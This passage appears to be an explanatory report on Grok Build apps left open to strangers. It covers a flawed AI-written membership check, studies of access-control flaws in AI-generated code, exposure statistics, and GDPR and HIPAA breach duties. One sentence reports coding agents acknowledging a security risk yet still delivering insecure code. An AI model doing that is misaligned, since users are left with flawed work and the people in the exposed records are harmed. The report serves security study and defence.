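        show the customers
    else:
        refuse entry
```

In this version, people get on the list when the owner invites them, rather than when they sign in. Swapping the two steps in the faulty code would not have been enough, because people would still have needed another way to get on the list.

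Many apps create a record for each new user at the first sign-in, which is correct for a shop or a game because anyone may join. Grok may have made the mistake by copying this pattern into an app where it does not belong, though this is a guess.

The maker of such an app would have trouble noticing the error. When Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev try it, each has to sign in and can then reach the customers, as intended. The error appears only when an outsider tries the app. Reading the code would also reveal it, but people who build apps this way often don't read the code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an experiment on 400 AI-generated web apps, notes that an AI agent's choices about authentication become the app's security, often without a human reading the relevant lines.

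### Why the check has to run on the server

Part of a web app runs in the visitor's browser, and part runs on a server, a computer that the visitor does not control. A visitor can read or change the code sent to the browser, or send requests to the server without using the page. So a password left in the page's code is no longer secret, and a membership check that runs only in the browser does not protect anything.

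Hiding the customer table from Eve is therefore not enough if the server still sends her the records on request. Popular AI points out that authorization has to cover the data as well as the screen.

The server also has to check whether a user may make each kind of request, because hiding the delete button from Eve does not stop her from sending a delete request. Sometimes permission also depends on the individual record. *ABSENTIA* (2026), a paper on detecting such flaws, describes a server that returns an invoice without verifying that it belongs to the person asking. A customer who may see invoice 17 could change the number to 18 and read someone else's.

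With so many places to check, it is easy to miss one. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes an app in which an AI agent wrote a check for a new group of requests but left eleven older ones without it. Another app went live with sign-in code that logged people in without verifying their passwords and contained a note to add verification later.

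Automated tools have trouble finding these gaps because code with a missing check works normally for its intended users. ABSENTIA, which has AI agents work through an app's code systematically, found 19 of 30 known access-control flaws.

### What two apps can establish

Claroc's customer list shows that Grok can write a sign-in that lets in everyone. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because only one of the two apps had a sign-in. Even if Grok made this mistake in only one out of twenty team apps, Claroc would have had a 5% chance of seeing it in its one test.

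AI agents also produce different code from one run to the next. Deng and colleagues had agents repeat the same task three times under identical conditions, and in 22% of cases (123 of 560) a particular flaw appeared in some runs but not others. Claroc might have got a correct customer list if it had sent the same prompt again.

The firm changed data only in its own two apps. It could not properly test other people's apps, because that would have meant signing in and tampering with real records. It is therefore unknown how many of the 35,578 open apps also let visitors change or delete records, or how many have the same error in their sign-in.

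### How often AI-written code gets access wrong

Other researchers have used much larger samples, though the studies below did not test Grok Build.

The study by Deng and colleagues is the most relevant because it covers live apps written almost entirely by AI. They collected 9,041 open-source apps made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or Lovable, a service that, like Grok Build, turns written requests into apps. AI had written at least 90% of the code in each. The researchers randomly picked 200 of the 984 web apps that were live. AI agents searched each app's code for flaws four times, and another agent tried to confirm the flaws with harmless probes. Two of the researchers then checked the remaining candidates by hand and kept only those both considered exploitable.

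They found access-control flaws, meaning missing or incomplete authorization checks, in 64% of the apps and authentication flaws in about half. Of the 339 access-control flaws, 261 were in the apps' backend code, where the check matters most. One affected app, which belonged to a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information.

The 64% is probably too high for Grok apps as a whole, since most have little to protect. It may be closer to the true rate for apps that hold a team's records. The researchers could also read the source code of every app in the sample, and an outsider without it would find fewer flaws.

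More than half of the flaws they found (55.5%) broke a necessary security rule that the user had not mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested that situation under controlled conditions in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 real flaws from existing software, removed the code around each one, and had AI agents write it again. Each flaw gave three tasks, ranging from a single function to a large part of the program, for 450 in total. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

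Six leading models wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25%. On the access-control tasks, the models averaged 18%, ranging from 12% to 25%.

These tasks were harder than building a simple customer list, so the 18% is not an estimate for ordinary apps. The researchers favoured flaws that took a lot of code to repair, and every one had been present in the original software. Comparing types of flaw is more useful. The models did best, at 34%, on memory errors, where the right check depends mostly on the code at hand. They did worse on rules about who may do what, which depend on how people will use the program.

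This explanation only partly fits Claroc's customer list. Grok included a membership check in the list's code, so it had not overlooked the rule, but the check as written had no effect.

Human programmers make these mistakes too. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the risks to web applications, puts broken access control first. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) reports that missing authorization rose from ninth to fourth place in the 2025 list of dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, an American research organisation. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues had people and AI build the same apps, so their results do not show that AI does worse than a professional. But unlike a professional team, someone who builds a customer list in a chat window may have nobody to review the code before release.

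### The missing database rules in Lovable apps

In 2025 a flaw in apps made with Lovable was listed in the public register of security vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757. Insufficient row-level security in the apps' databases caused the flaw.

Row-level security is a set of rules inside a database that decide, for each row of a table, who may read or change it. The rules matter most when the page in the visitor's browser queries the database directly. There is then no other server code in between to check the request, so the database has to do it. For a table of orders, a rule might look like this:

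```
a person may read an order only if
    the order belongs to the person signed in
```

Without the rule, the app can still look right, because its page requests and displays only the visitor's own orders. But someone who sends the database a broader request can get everyone's orders. In the Lovable case, attackers could reach users' data without signing in. That flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

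Cornelißen sees the same pattern in the Grok exposure and in apps built on the database service Supabase without access rules. Claroc's contact list is the closest match, because its database let anyone add a row. The open Grok apps in general are less similar, because their sharing setting was what exposed them. The maker of a Lovable app could put a sign-in on the front page and still leave the database behind it open.

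The register entry does not show how common the problem is. Deng and colleagues' random sample is better evidence of that. They found flaws of some kind in similarly high shares of the apps made with Lovable and those made with Claude Code.

### Whether newer models and better prompts help

Deng and colleagues also tested whether a stronger model or a different prompt would have avoided the flaws. They took 70 flaws, some of them in access control, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They did this three times per flaw with each of eight set-ups, for a total of 1,680 runs. The table shows seven of the set-ups.

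| Model | Change to the set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna (weakest) | none | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (middle) | none | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (strongest) | none | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | prompt asks for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
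| GPT-5.6-Terra | prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The middle model did much better than the weakest, but the strongest did no better than the middle one. Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate. Detailed technical instructions raised it, apparently because the agent followed them literally and left out protections it might otherwise have added. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent had acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code.

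Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, which raised GPT-5.6-Sol's share of working and secure solutions from 25% to 46%. Two other models gained about 16 and 17 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. Even with the added sentence, every model they retested failed on more than half of the tasks.

*The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) found that AI assistants did not reliably write secure sign-in systems from a basic prompt. They did better with guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, and some of the more advanced models added protections that were not in the guidance. Several of the improvements concerned password handling, which would not have protected Claroc's customer list, because Google had already identified the uninvited visitor correctly and the app then wrongly let them in.

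## How many apps were open, and how many held private data

Claroc started with 43,601 hostnames ending in grok.me, which it had collected from passive DNS archives and by other common methods of finding subdomains. It then loaded each app's first page once, without signing in. Popular AI gives the number at each stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of live apps |
|---|---|---|
| Hostnames found | 43,601 | |
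| Addresses tried | 43,551 | |
| Live apps | 37,571 | 100% |
| Live apps that opened | 35,578 | 94.7% |
| Live apps that answered with a 401 | 1,993 | 5.3% |

The remaining 5,980 addresses that Claroc tried did not lead to a live app. Some makers had presumably unpublished their apps, perhaps after noticing that strangers could get in. The count of 35,578 includes only apps that were open when Claroc looked, so it leaves out any that were open earlier but had since been unpublished.

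### What the 94.7% covers

The percentage applies only to the live apps that Claroc found and tried, as Le Monde Informatique points out. The summary of 凤凰网's article wrongly applies it to all 43,551 addresses tried, of which 81.7% were open, though the article itself gets this right. The article's headline says that more than nine in ten Grok apps open without a login, and Cornelißen writes that 95% of published Grok apps were open. Both claims go beyond the evidence, because nobody outside SpaceXSI knows how many apps people have published, and Claroc's list is not a random sample of them.

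Claroc also judged whether an app was "open" only by requesting its first page. A stranger could load the first page of Claroc's test customer list and see its sign-in buttons, so an app like this would presumably count as open even if its sign-in worked perfectly. Some of the 35,578 apps may therefore have shown strangers only a login form.

### Apps that were meant to be public

Most of the open apps were games, calculators and landing pages (simple pages that promote a product or event). xAI suggested similar projects on the beta's product page, which lists landing pages, puzzles, arcade racers and portfolios, and a portfolio is of little use if only its owner can open it.

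Every showcase app in SpaceXSI's August announcement was also public at its own grok.me link, so the 35,578 open apps would include any of these that Claroc found. The number of open apps is therefore a poor measure of how many people made a mistake, and to judge that we need to know what the apps contained.

### Three estimates of sensitive content

Claroc gave three estimates. The app counts in the first two rows and the percentages in the third were calculated from the 35,578 open apps.

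| What the apps contained | Share of open apps | Number of apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive or internal material | about 10% | about 3,560 |
| Material Claroc rated high or critical | about 2% | about 710 |
| Private data | 1.8% to 2.2% | 650 to 800 |

The Hacker News describes the first and broadest category as internal business or personal data, which could range from a small firm's price calculations to a patient's lab results. About a fifth as many apps held what Claroc called private data.

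The other two estimates are almost the same size, since 2% of the open apps is near the middle of the range from 650 to 800. They may describe largely the same apps, one as a share and the other as a number, or they may overlap only in part. An app with a confidential sales plan might be highly sensitive without containing anyone's private data, while one with a sports club's member list might contain private data without being rated highly sensitive. Adding the two estimates together would probably count many apps twice.

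Drawing these lines is partly a matter of judgement. A plumber's landing page contains a name and a phone number, which are legally personal data, but the plumber wants customers to see them. Invented data is another difficulty. Claroc filled its own two test apps with made-up records, and other makers probably did the same while trying out the tool. A researcher who opens a list of plausible customer names often can't tell whether the customers exist.

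### From a sample to an estimate

At two minutes each, one person would need about 1,190 hours, or roughly seven months of full-time work, to read all 35,578 apps. Claroc combined automated screening with manual review, according to Popular AI, and Cornelißen writes that it extrapolated the figure of 650 to 800 from a sample. Neither gives the sample size or explains whether the range is a statistical margin of error.

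To get a 95% confidence interval as narrow as 650 to 800 apps, Claroc would have had to review nearly 12,000 randomly chosen open apps. If it had picked 500 at random and found private data in 10 of them, the estimate would be 2%, or about 710 apps in total. With so few cases, chance matters a lot, and the interval would run from about 390 to 1,300 apps.

Screening the apps first makes a much smaller sample sufficient. Suppose a program marks 3,560 apps as possibly sensitive, and researchers read 1,000 of these, chosen at random. If 204 contain private data, the calculation is:

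204 ÷ 1,000 × 3,560 = 726

The 95% confidence interval would now be about 650 to 800, the same as Claroc's range. A small team could realistically read a thousand apps. This doesn't prove that Claroc worked this way, because the range could also reflect judgement, with 650 clear cases and another 150 that the researchers were unsure about.

The two methods can fail in different ways. A program that searches for things like email addresses and the word "confidential" will flag many harmless pages. Suppose that 2% of the open apps contain serious material, and that the program catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

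- It correctly flags about 640 apps.
- It wrongly flags about 1,740 apps.
- It misses about 70 apps with serious material.

Only about 27% of the flagged apps would be correctly flagged. Manual review can remove most of the false alarms, but it will not find the 70 missed apps unless someone also reads a sample of the pages that the program marked as harmless.

A program that reads text might miss private data in a photographed document or a ward rota that uses only first names. If it loaded only the first page, it would also miss records that appear after a visitor clicks a button. These gaps would make Claroc's estimates too low, while counting invented data or deliberately public contact details as private would make them too high. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

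### Which apps were missing from the list

Januschewsky writes that a Grok app's address enters passive DNS databases the first time someone opens the app. Cornelißen similarly said that a search for Muse links returned every shared conversation anyone had ever opened. If this were right, Claroc's list would include nearly all published Grok apps, since almost every maker opens their own app at least once.

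The archives are incomplete. A game that thousands of people open through different internet providers will almost certainly appear in at least one archive, but a rota that a dozen nurses open through one hospital's network might not appear in any.

Closed apps have fewer visitors, so open ones are probably overrepresented. How much this matters depends on how much likelier an open app was to be on the list than a closed one. If it was *k* times likelier, the true share of open apps among all live published apps would be:

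35,578 ÷ (35,578 + 1,993 × *k*)

| How much likelier an open app was to be listed (*k*) | Share of live published apps that were open |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 94.7% |
| 3 times | 85.6% |
| 5 times | 78.1% |
| 10 times | 64.1% |

The exact figure of 94.7% is uncertain, but the conclusion that most published apps were open is robust. Even if open apps were ten times more likely to be listed than closed ones, nearly two-thirds of published apps would have been open. These figures exclude projects that people built in the chat and never published.

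The same problem affects the estimate that one open app in ten held sensitive or internal material. If such apps were half as likely as games and landing pages to be listed, the true share would be about 18%. They could also have been more likely to be listed, because staff may open a work tool every day for months, while many games attract visitors only briefly.

Some names came from sources other than passive DNS, which adds another bias. Common ways of finding subdomains include trying ordinary words, which favours apps with short, memorable names over those with four random words. About half the names on the list did not follow the four-word pattern. Many of these were presumably chosen by the apps' makers, perhaps because they wanted people to remember them.

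Apps that Claroc missed could raise or lower the percentages, but they can only add to the number of open apps, so 35,578 is a minimum for the time when Claroc looked. The estimate of 3,560 apps with sensitive or internal material could be too high, because Claroc may have misjudged what some of them contained.

### "Thousands of users"

Dent wrote that sensitive data had leaked from thousands of users. If "users" means the people who made the apps, the claim is plausible only on Claroc's broadest estimate, which counts roughly 3,560 apps with sensitive or internal material. Those apps could well have had more than 2,000 makers, while the 650 to 800 apps with private data probably had fewer than 1,000 makers.

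The apps contained data about thousands of people. The hospital roster alone listed more than 3,500 employees. Most of these people had probably never used Grok Build.

24 Канал referred to confidential documents belonging to "thousands of users and companies". Claroc identified 30 organisations besides SpaceXSI and X. The number is probably higher, because an app can hold a firm's records without naming the firm, but there is no evidence that it is in the thousands.

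A fair summary is that about 35,600 apps were open and several hundred of them probably held private data. "35,000 leaked apps" would overstate the findings because it counts harmless apps, such as calculators, as leaks. "Thousands of private apps" would also overstate them, since only the broadest estimate reaches the thousands.

### The Red Access survey of May 2026

Six months before Claroc's report, another security firm, Red Access, published a survey of apps made or hosted with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. The first three let people build apps by describing them to an AI, and Netlify is best known for hosting websites. Red Access counted about 380,000 publicly accessible assets and singled out about 5,000 as a concern.

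Accounts of the survey differ on how many apps exposed sensitive data. SOFX, a news site, reported that 5,000 apps without authentication were leaking corporate and medical data. OffSeq's *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal*, which appears to describe the same research, counts just over 2,000. It says these apps connected to companies' working systems and often gave visitors administrator access by default.

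The two numbers most likely describe different stages of the survey. Red Access may have found about 5,000 apps with little or no access control and then established that about 2,000 of them, or 40%, held sensitive data. In that case, SOFX's headline applied a description of the smaller group to the larger one. The three numbers would then follow a pattern similar to Claroc's, with many public pages, fewer that looked worrying, and fewer still with confirmed sensitive content.

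It is tempting to put the two surveys side by side:

| Survey | Starting number | Singled out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Access, apps of concern | 380,000 public assets | about 5,000 | 1.3% |
| Red Access, lower figure | 380,000 public assets | just over 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Claroc, sensitive or internal material | 35,578 open apps | about 3,560 | 10% |
| Claroc, private data | 35,578 open apps | 650 to 800 | 1.8% to 2.2% |

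The first and third rows aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Grok apps were nearly eight times as likely to expose sensitive material. "Asset" is a looser term than "app", and a single app may account for several assets. The two firms also used different search methods and different definitions of "sensitive". Red Access seems to have concentrated on company data, whereas Claroc's broadest category also includes personal data unrelated to a business.

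Claroc's estimate for private data is somewhat more comparable to the Red Access figures, because both firms tried to identify the more serious cases among a large number of public pages. These shares range from about 0.5% to 2.2%. The difference is small enough that the firms' definitions could explain all of it, so the surveys do not show whether Grok was better or worse than the other services.

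The Red Access survey has no figure comparable to Claroc's 94.7%. Claroc counted both open and closed apps, so it could calculate what share of them was open. Red Access started with assets that were already public, so its share would always be 100%. Deng and colleagues found access-control flaws in 64% of AI-written apps, but that figure isn't comparable either, because they searched the apps' code for ways around the protections and did not count pages that anyone could open.

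A fair comparison would use the same archives to collect apps from Grok, ChatGPT, Lovable and the other services in the same week. The same reviewers would then read a random sample from each, without knowing which service an app came from. Judging by the published figures, nobody has done this.

The two surveys differ less on how such exposures happen. SOFX quotes Dor Zvi of Red Access as saying that anyone in a company can now generate an app without "any development cycle or any security check", and that people start using these apps at work without asking anyone. He compared the problem to the earlier wave of misconfigured Amazon storage folders, which exposed data from Verizon and other companies on the web.

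A May security advisory from Tech Jack Solutions (2026) said that none of the four services seemed to have made apps private by default before Red Access published its findings. That month, Replit promoted a new tool for finding risky apps and dealing with them in bulk, but according to SOFX, the company did not say whether the tool covered apps that were already exposed. SpaceXSI launched its own app builder less than three months later.

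## What the open apps contained and when exposure is a data breach

An open app can harm a company by exposing its plans, or people by exposing their records. The person who made the app may not be among those harmed. Claroc's published examples include both kinds of harm, but the firm chose the cases it thought worth describing. They therefore show how bad the worst apps were and give little evidence about a typical one.

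### Sales plans and customer lists

The press described mostly sales material from the 24 SpaceXSI and X staff apps. Cornelißen writes that one app held a confidential onboarding plan for a new salesperson, including the addresses of internal systems. An outsider would normally still need a password to get into those systems, but the addresses show which login pages to attack and would make a fake email to the new employee more convincing.

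Another app was a map of sales territories covering 594 customer accounts. henry describes an internal SpaceXSI sales tool, possibly the same app, that contained strategic customers, possible deals and details of internal teams. A competitor could use either to see which customers SpaceXSI cares about most.

The staff apps also included advertising proposals and campaign reports, according to Popular AI. X had written one of the proposals for a US federal agency and marked it confidential, presumably as a commercial label and not a government classification. Proposals like this usually contain prices, which other advertisers could use to bargain for a better deal. A campaign report describes how a customer's ads performed, so it may expose the customer's secrets as well as X's.

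Data-breach laws protect individuals, so a company that exposes its own sales plan generally doesn't have to notify anyone unless the plan contains personal data or a contract requires it. The company can still use trade-secret law, but in the United States and the EU, information only counts as a trade secret if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A competitor sued for using the map could argue that a company that lets its staff publish customer lists at open addresses has not taken such steps. SpaceXSI could answer that it generally protects the data and that one employee made a mistake.

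### Patients, employees and job applicants

The personal records came from many kinds of workplace. This table combines details from The Hacker News, henry and 凤凰网.

| App | People in it | What strangers could see |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care briefing | 1 patient | Lab results, imaging, ventilator status |
| Hospital group's staff list | More than 3,500 employees | A searchable list of staff |
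| Fire department's shift board | Number not reported | Firefighters' shifts, updated live |
| Tesla service-centre scoresheet | 22 technicians | Names, efficiency, bonuses |
| Job applications | Number not reported | Names and email addresses |
| Contractor's timesheet | 18 account holders | Passwords in plain text |

The patient's briefing is the most sensitive record, but some of the more mundane records could also do damage. A live shift board shows who is on duty, and therefore who is probably not at home. A list of hospital staff helps a caller pose as a colleague. Even an applicant's name and email address could reveal the application to a current boss who doesn't know about it.

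Only part of the coverage mentions two further sets of records. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) mentions both in its headline. Wykop's *Grok Build udostępniał projekty każdemu z linkiem. Wyciekły dane Tesli i SpaceX*, a user's short summary on a Polish link-sharing site, refers to medical data on 3,784 employees of a construction firm and a list of people on a US Navy contract. The headline counts exams while the summary counts employees, but the figures would match if each employee had one exam. The records are plausible because Claroc found internal data from both construction and defence, though there is less evidence for their details than for the hospital list.

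If the figure of 3,784 people is right, that app, the hospital list, the briefing, the scoresheet and the timesheet together held data on more than 7,300 people. A few people could have built all five. The patient on a ventilator almost certainly did not create the briefing, and a manager presumably scored the Tesla technicians.

Hardly anyone in these records chose to publish the apps, which weakens SpaceXSI's reply that makers choose to publish them. The people in the records also could not have corrected the setting. A technician whose bonus was on the open web would have needed to know that the scoresheet existed, that it was a Grok app, and that its address was in a DNS archive.

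### The passwords in the timesheet's code

The contractor's timesheet app exposed the passwords of 18 accounts because they were in a script that every visitor's browser downloaded. A simplified version with invented names and passwords might look like this:

```
accounts:
    Ana, password "sunflower7"
    Ben, password "harbour-22"

when someone enters a name and password:
    if they match an entry in the list:
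        open that person's timesheet
```

The app may well have looked protected, because an employee who opened it would have had to enter a password. But the list reached the browser before anyone typed anything:

1. A visitor opens the app's address, and the browser requests the page.
2. The server sends the page and its script.
3. The browser runs its copy of the script, which displays the sign-in form.
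4. The visitor opens the browser's developer tools, a standard set of menus for inspecting pages, and reads the script.

The fourth step takes a few seconds and no special skill. A website cannot prevent it, because a browser has to receive a script to run it. Programmers often compress scripts by shortening names and removing spaces, which makes the code hard to read but doesn't change a password stored as plain text, so a search will still find it.

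Like a membership check, a password check should run on the server. The server does not need to store the password. It can store a hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. When Ana signs in, the server hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copied the stored hashes would still have to guess the passwords one by one.

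With the contractor's list, a stranger could have tried to sign in as an employee and change the recorded hours. The greater danger is probably to employees' other accounts, since many people reuse passwords. Someone who had Ana's work password could try it on her email and, if it worked, reset her other passwords from there.

According to Popular AI, Claroc says it did not use any of the credentials it found. That was the right decision, but it means Claroc could not tell whether the passwords still worked or what they gave access to. Either way, the 18 people should change them everywhere they used them. Closing the app would stop new visitors from downloading the script but would not remove it from computers that already had it.

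### The 30 other organisations

Claroc identified 30 other organisations, besides SpaceXSI and X, whose internal data was in the open apps. The Hacker News reports that their fields include construction, energy, healthcare and defence. Of the 30, 26 have more than 1,000 employees, and 6 are in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue.

Large companies are easier to identify, so their prominence among the known cases doesn't show that this was mainly a problem of large companies. A researcher who sees a famous logo on a staff list can name the employer at once, but a list of 12 customers with no company name might belong to any of many small firms. Large companies also have more employees who might try a new tool, so they would be overrepresented even if employees at all companies were equally careful.

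An organisation could be among the 30 even if its management had never approved Grok Build. Security staff call software used at work without approval "shadow IT". A supplier, consultant or former employee could also have made the app and put the organisation's data there. Some of the 30 may have had strict rules about patient or customer data that their approved systems enforced but a Grok app did not.

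Claroc does not name the organisations, but henry and Wykop both name Tesla as the source of the scoresheet. Tesla is a Fortune 500 company, so it could be one of the six. Without the other names, a hospital could not learn from the news that its own patient was involved. It would have to hear from someone who knew, or ask its staff what they had published.

### Exposed, accessed, copied and misused

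Several different things can happen to a record on an open page, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Stage | Meaning | Evidence from the Grok apps |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | An outsider could open the record | Established for the records Claroc found |
| Accessed | An outsider opened it | Established for Claroc, unknown for anyone else |
| Copied | An outsider kept it | Unknown for anyone other than Claroc |
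| Misused | Someone used it to cause harm | No reported case |

Someone at Claroc read an intensive-care patient's results without the hospital's permission, which complicates the common claim that the data was "only exposed". Claroc did this to report the problem, which makes harm much less likely, but the firm was still an outsider.

Server logs might show whether other outsiders visited. Web servers commonly record the time of each request, the page requested and the visitor's network address. If the briefing's log showed ten visits, nine from the hospital's network and one from Claroc, the hospital could be fairly confident that nobody else had read it. A hundred visits from unfamiliar addresses would be more worrying, though some might come from nurses using their phones at home.

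SpaceXSI runs the servers for grok.me, so it is the most likely to have such logs. The maker of an app might not be able to see them, and companies often delete logs after a few weeks or months. So a hospital that wanted to know who had opened its briefing would have had to ask SpaceXSI quickly.

The lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that none happened. Most of the coverage appeared within three days of Claroc's report, and someone who collected passwords could wait months before trying them. A victim of fraud would also have trouble tracing it to a Grok app they had never heard of.

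### The intensive-care briefing under EU law

Whether exposing a record counts as a data breach depends on which law applies. The accounts do not give the hospital's location, so suppose first that it is in the EU and that the patient could be identified.

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The definition includes accidents, so the exposure could still be a breach even if the hospital's employee meant well.

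Under the GDPR, security includes how an organisation trains and supervises its staff as well as how its computers work. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on breaches treat a letter sent to the wrong person as a breach, even though the postal service worked perfectly. An employee who publishes a patient's results by mistake has made the same kind of error, with a much larger possible audience. SpaceXSI or the hospital might object that there was no "breach of security" because the server applied the sharing setting correctly, but that is a reasonable objection only to calling the case a hack.

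If no outsider ever opened the page, a breach can probably still have occurred, although this is more open to argument. Elsewhere in its definitions, the GDPR describes disclosure as including "otherwise making available", which fits a page on the open web. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took a broad view in September 2024, when it fined Meta €91 million over passwords stored in plain text on the company's internal systems. It found that Meta should have reported a breach, even though outsiders had no access to the passwords. The hospital need not settle this for the briefing, because Claroc did open the page.

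The hospital would then have to decide whom to tell:

- **The regulator.** Article 33 requires a report without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. A late report must explain the delay.
- **The patient.** Article 34 requires the hospital to tell the patient without undue delay if the breach is likely to cause a high risk. There are exceptions, for instance if strong encryption made the data unreadable or if later steps removed the high risk.

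If someone had given the hospital convincing evidence at 10 o'clock on Tuesday, 10 November, it would have had until about 10 o'clock on Friday to report the breach, and it could have sent missing details later. If the first message raises only a suspicion, the Board's guidelines allow a short investigation before the reporting period starts. The hospital must keep a record of every breach, even one it does not have to report.

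The GDPR gives health data special protection, and anyone who loaded the page could read the briefing, so a report to the regulator seems clearly necessary. Whether the hospital must also tell the patient is less clear. If logs showed that Claroc was the only outsider to open the page, and Claroc confirmed that it had deleted its copy, the hospital could argue that there was no longer a high risk to the patient. Without logs, the hospital would struggle to show this, and telling the patient would be safer.

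Whether anyone accessed the exposed data also affects compensation. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency that fear of future misuse can itself count as damage. It limited this principle in January 2024, in a case against the retailer MediaMarktSaturn, whose staff had handed a customer's papers to the wrong person and recovered them within about half an hour. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough if no third party had learned what the papers contained. A patient whose briefing had been read would therefore have a stronger claim than a technician whose scoresheet nobody had opened, even if both files had been equally easy to find.

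### The same briefing under HIPAA

The main health-privacy law in the United States is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It covers most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, and the companies that handle patient records for them.

HIPAA's breach rule starts from a presumption. If someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses identifiable patient information in a way the privacy rules do not allow, the hospital must treat it as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. It has to consider at least four factors, which would apply to the briefing roughly as follows:

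1. **What the information was.** Lab results, imaging and ventilator status are sensitive. The chance of recognising the patient depends on whether the page included a name, a room number or a date of admission.
2. **Who received it.** Claroc is a less worrying reader than a criminal, though it has no duty of medical confidentiality. Other readers are unknown.
3. **Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it.** Claroc did.
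4. **How far the hospital has reduced the risk.** It could close the app and get Claroc's written assurance that it had deleted any copies, but it could not get one from an unknown visitor.

The missing logs matter because the hospital has to show that compromise was unlikely. It cannot rely on a lack of evidence that strangers visited the app, so without good logs it would probably have to notify the patient.

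The deadlines are longer than in the EU:

| | EU hospital under the GDPR | US hospital under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Report unless a risk to people is unlikely | Breach unless compromise is shown to be unlikely |
| Telling the patient | Without undue delay, if a high risk is likely | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery |
| Telling the regulator | Within 72 hours, where feasible | Within 60 days after the end of the year, for fewer than 500 patients |

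A US hospital that discovered the problem on 10 November 2026 would have until 9 January 2027 at the latest to tell the patient, and until 1 March 2027 to tell the Department of Health and Human Services. Under HIPAA, a breach also counts as discovered on the day the hospital would have known about it with reasonable diligence. A hospital that knew its staff used Grok Build and read about Claroc's report could therefore be treated as having discovered the breach, even if it made no inquiries.

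HIPAA excludes employment records that a hospital holds as an employer, so the list of 3,500 hospital employees would probably fall outside it. The medical data on construction workers might too, if it came from the employer's files, although the clinic that examined the workers would have its own duties. Under the GDPR, both would be personal data, and the medical data would also be health data.

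American states have their own breach laws, which usually cover only certain combinations of data. California's covers a username or email address together with a password that opens an online account, so the timesheet might qualify if it had users there. But the law applies when someone acquires the data without authorisation, or the company reasonably believes someone did. The contractor could argue that an open page alone does not establish either.

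### Facts that could change the result

Several details missing from the published accounts could change the hospital's duties:

- **Whether the patient was real.** If the maker invented the patient to try out the tool, there was no breach at all.
- **Whether the patient was identifiable.** If the page had no name or other identifying detail, it might fall outside both laws. A rare illness and an exact date could still be enough for a colleague or neighbour to recognise the person.
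- **Whether the patient was alive.** The GDPR does not cover the dead, though some European countries have added rules of their own. HIPAA protects a patient's information for 50 years after death, and the hospital would have to notify the next of kin if it had their address.
- **Who made the app.** "Briefing" suggests a doctor or nurse, but a relative might also have used Grok to keep track of a parent's condition.

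If a relative made the app, HIPAA would not apply, because it does not cover families. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, but the Court of Justice held in 2003 that publishing information to an unlimited number of people on the internet falls outside that exemption. A daughter who meant to share her father's test results only with her brother could therefore, in theory, have the duties of a data controller, though a regulator would probably have little interest in enforcing them against her.

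### Maker, employer or platform

If a hospital employee made the briefing for work, the hospital would normally have to assess and report the breach as the controller, because an employee doing the employer's work is usually not a separate controller. The hospital could discipline the employee but would still be responsible. In April 2024, the Court of Justice ruled against a company, juris, that had blamed an employee for ignoring its instructions, holding that a controller cannot avoid paying damages just by pointing to such a mistake.

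The answer might be different if the employee had taken the data for private reasons, such as to show friends an unusual case. The employee could then be a controller too. The hospital would still have to consider whether it had lost control of its patient's records, so it could not simply leave the matter to the employee.

SpaceXSI's position is less clear. If it stores personal data on a hospital's behalf, the GDPR treats it as a processor. It must then tell the hospital, as the controller, about a breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it, but it does not have to notify the patient. If an employee used a personal Grok account, SpaceXSI might not know that the hospital was involved or whom to contact. It might also argue that a customer's decision to publish a page was not a breach on its side.

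HIPAA has a similar category for companies, called business associates, which must notify the hospital within 60 days of discovering a breach. The hospital is supposed to sign a contract with a business associate before giving it patient records. According to the health department's guidance on cloud services, a provider that stores records for a hospital can be a business associate even without that contract. A provider that did not know it held patient records may have a defence if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known.

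There may also have been an earlier breach, unrelated to the sharing setting. If the hospital had no suitable contract with SpaceXSI, its employee may have disclosed the patient's results without permission by entering them into Grok. Choosing "Only you" would have kept strangers out of the finished app, but the hospital would still have had to assess the earlier disclosure.

Makers and employers therefore have more of the legal responsibility than the argument about Grok's defaults might suggest, but SpaceXSI has more of the information needed to meet it. It could tell from its systems which account published the briefing, when it went online and possibly who visited. The hospital has to make the decision but may have none of these facts until SpaceXSI supplies them.

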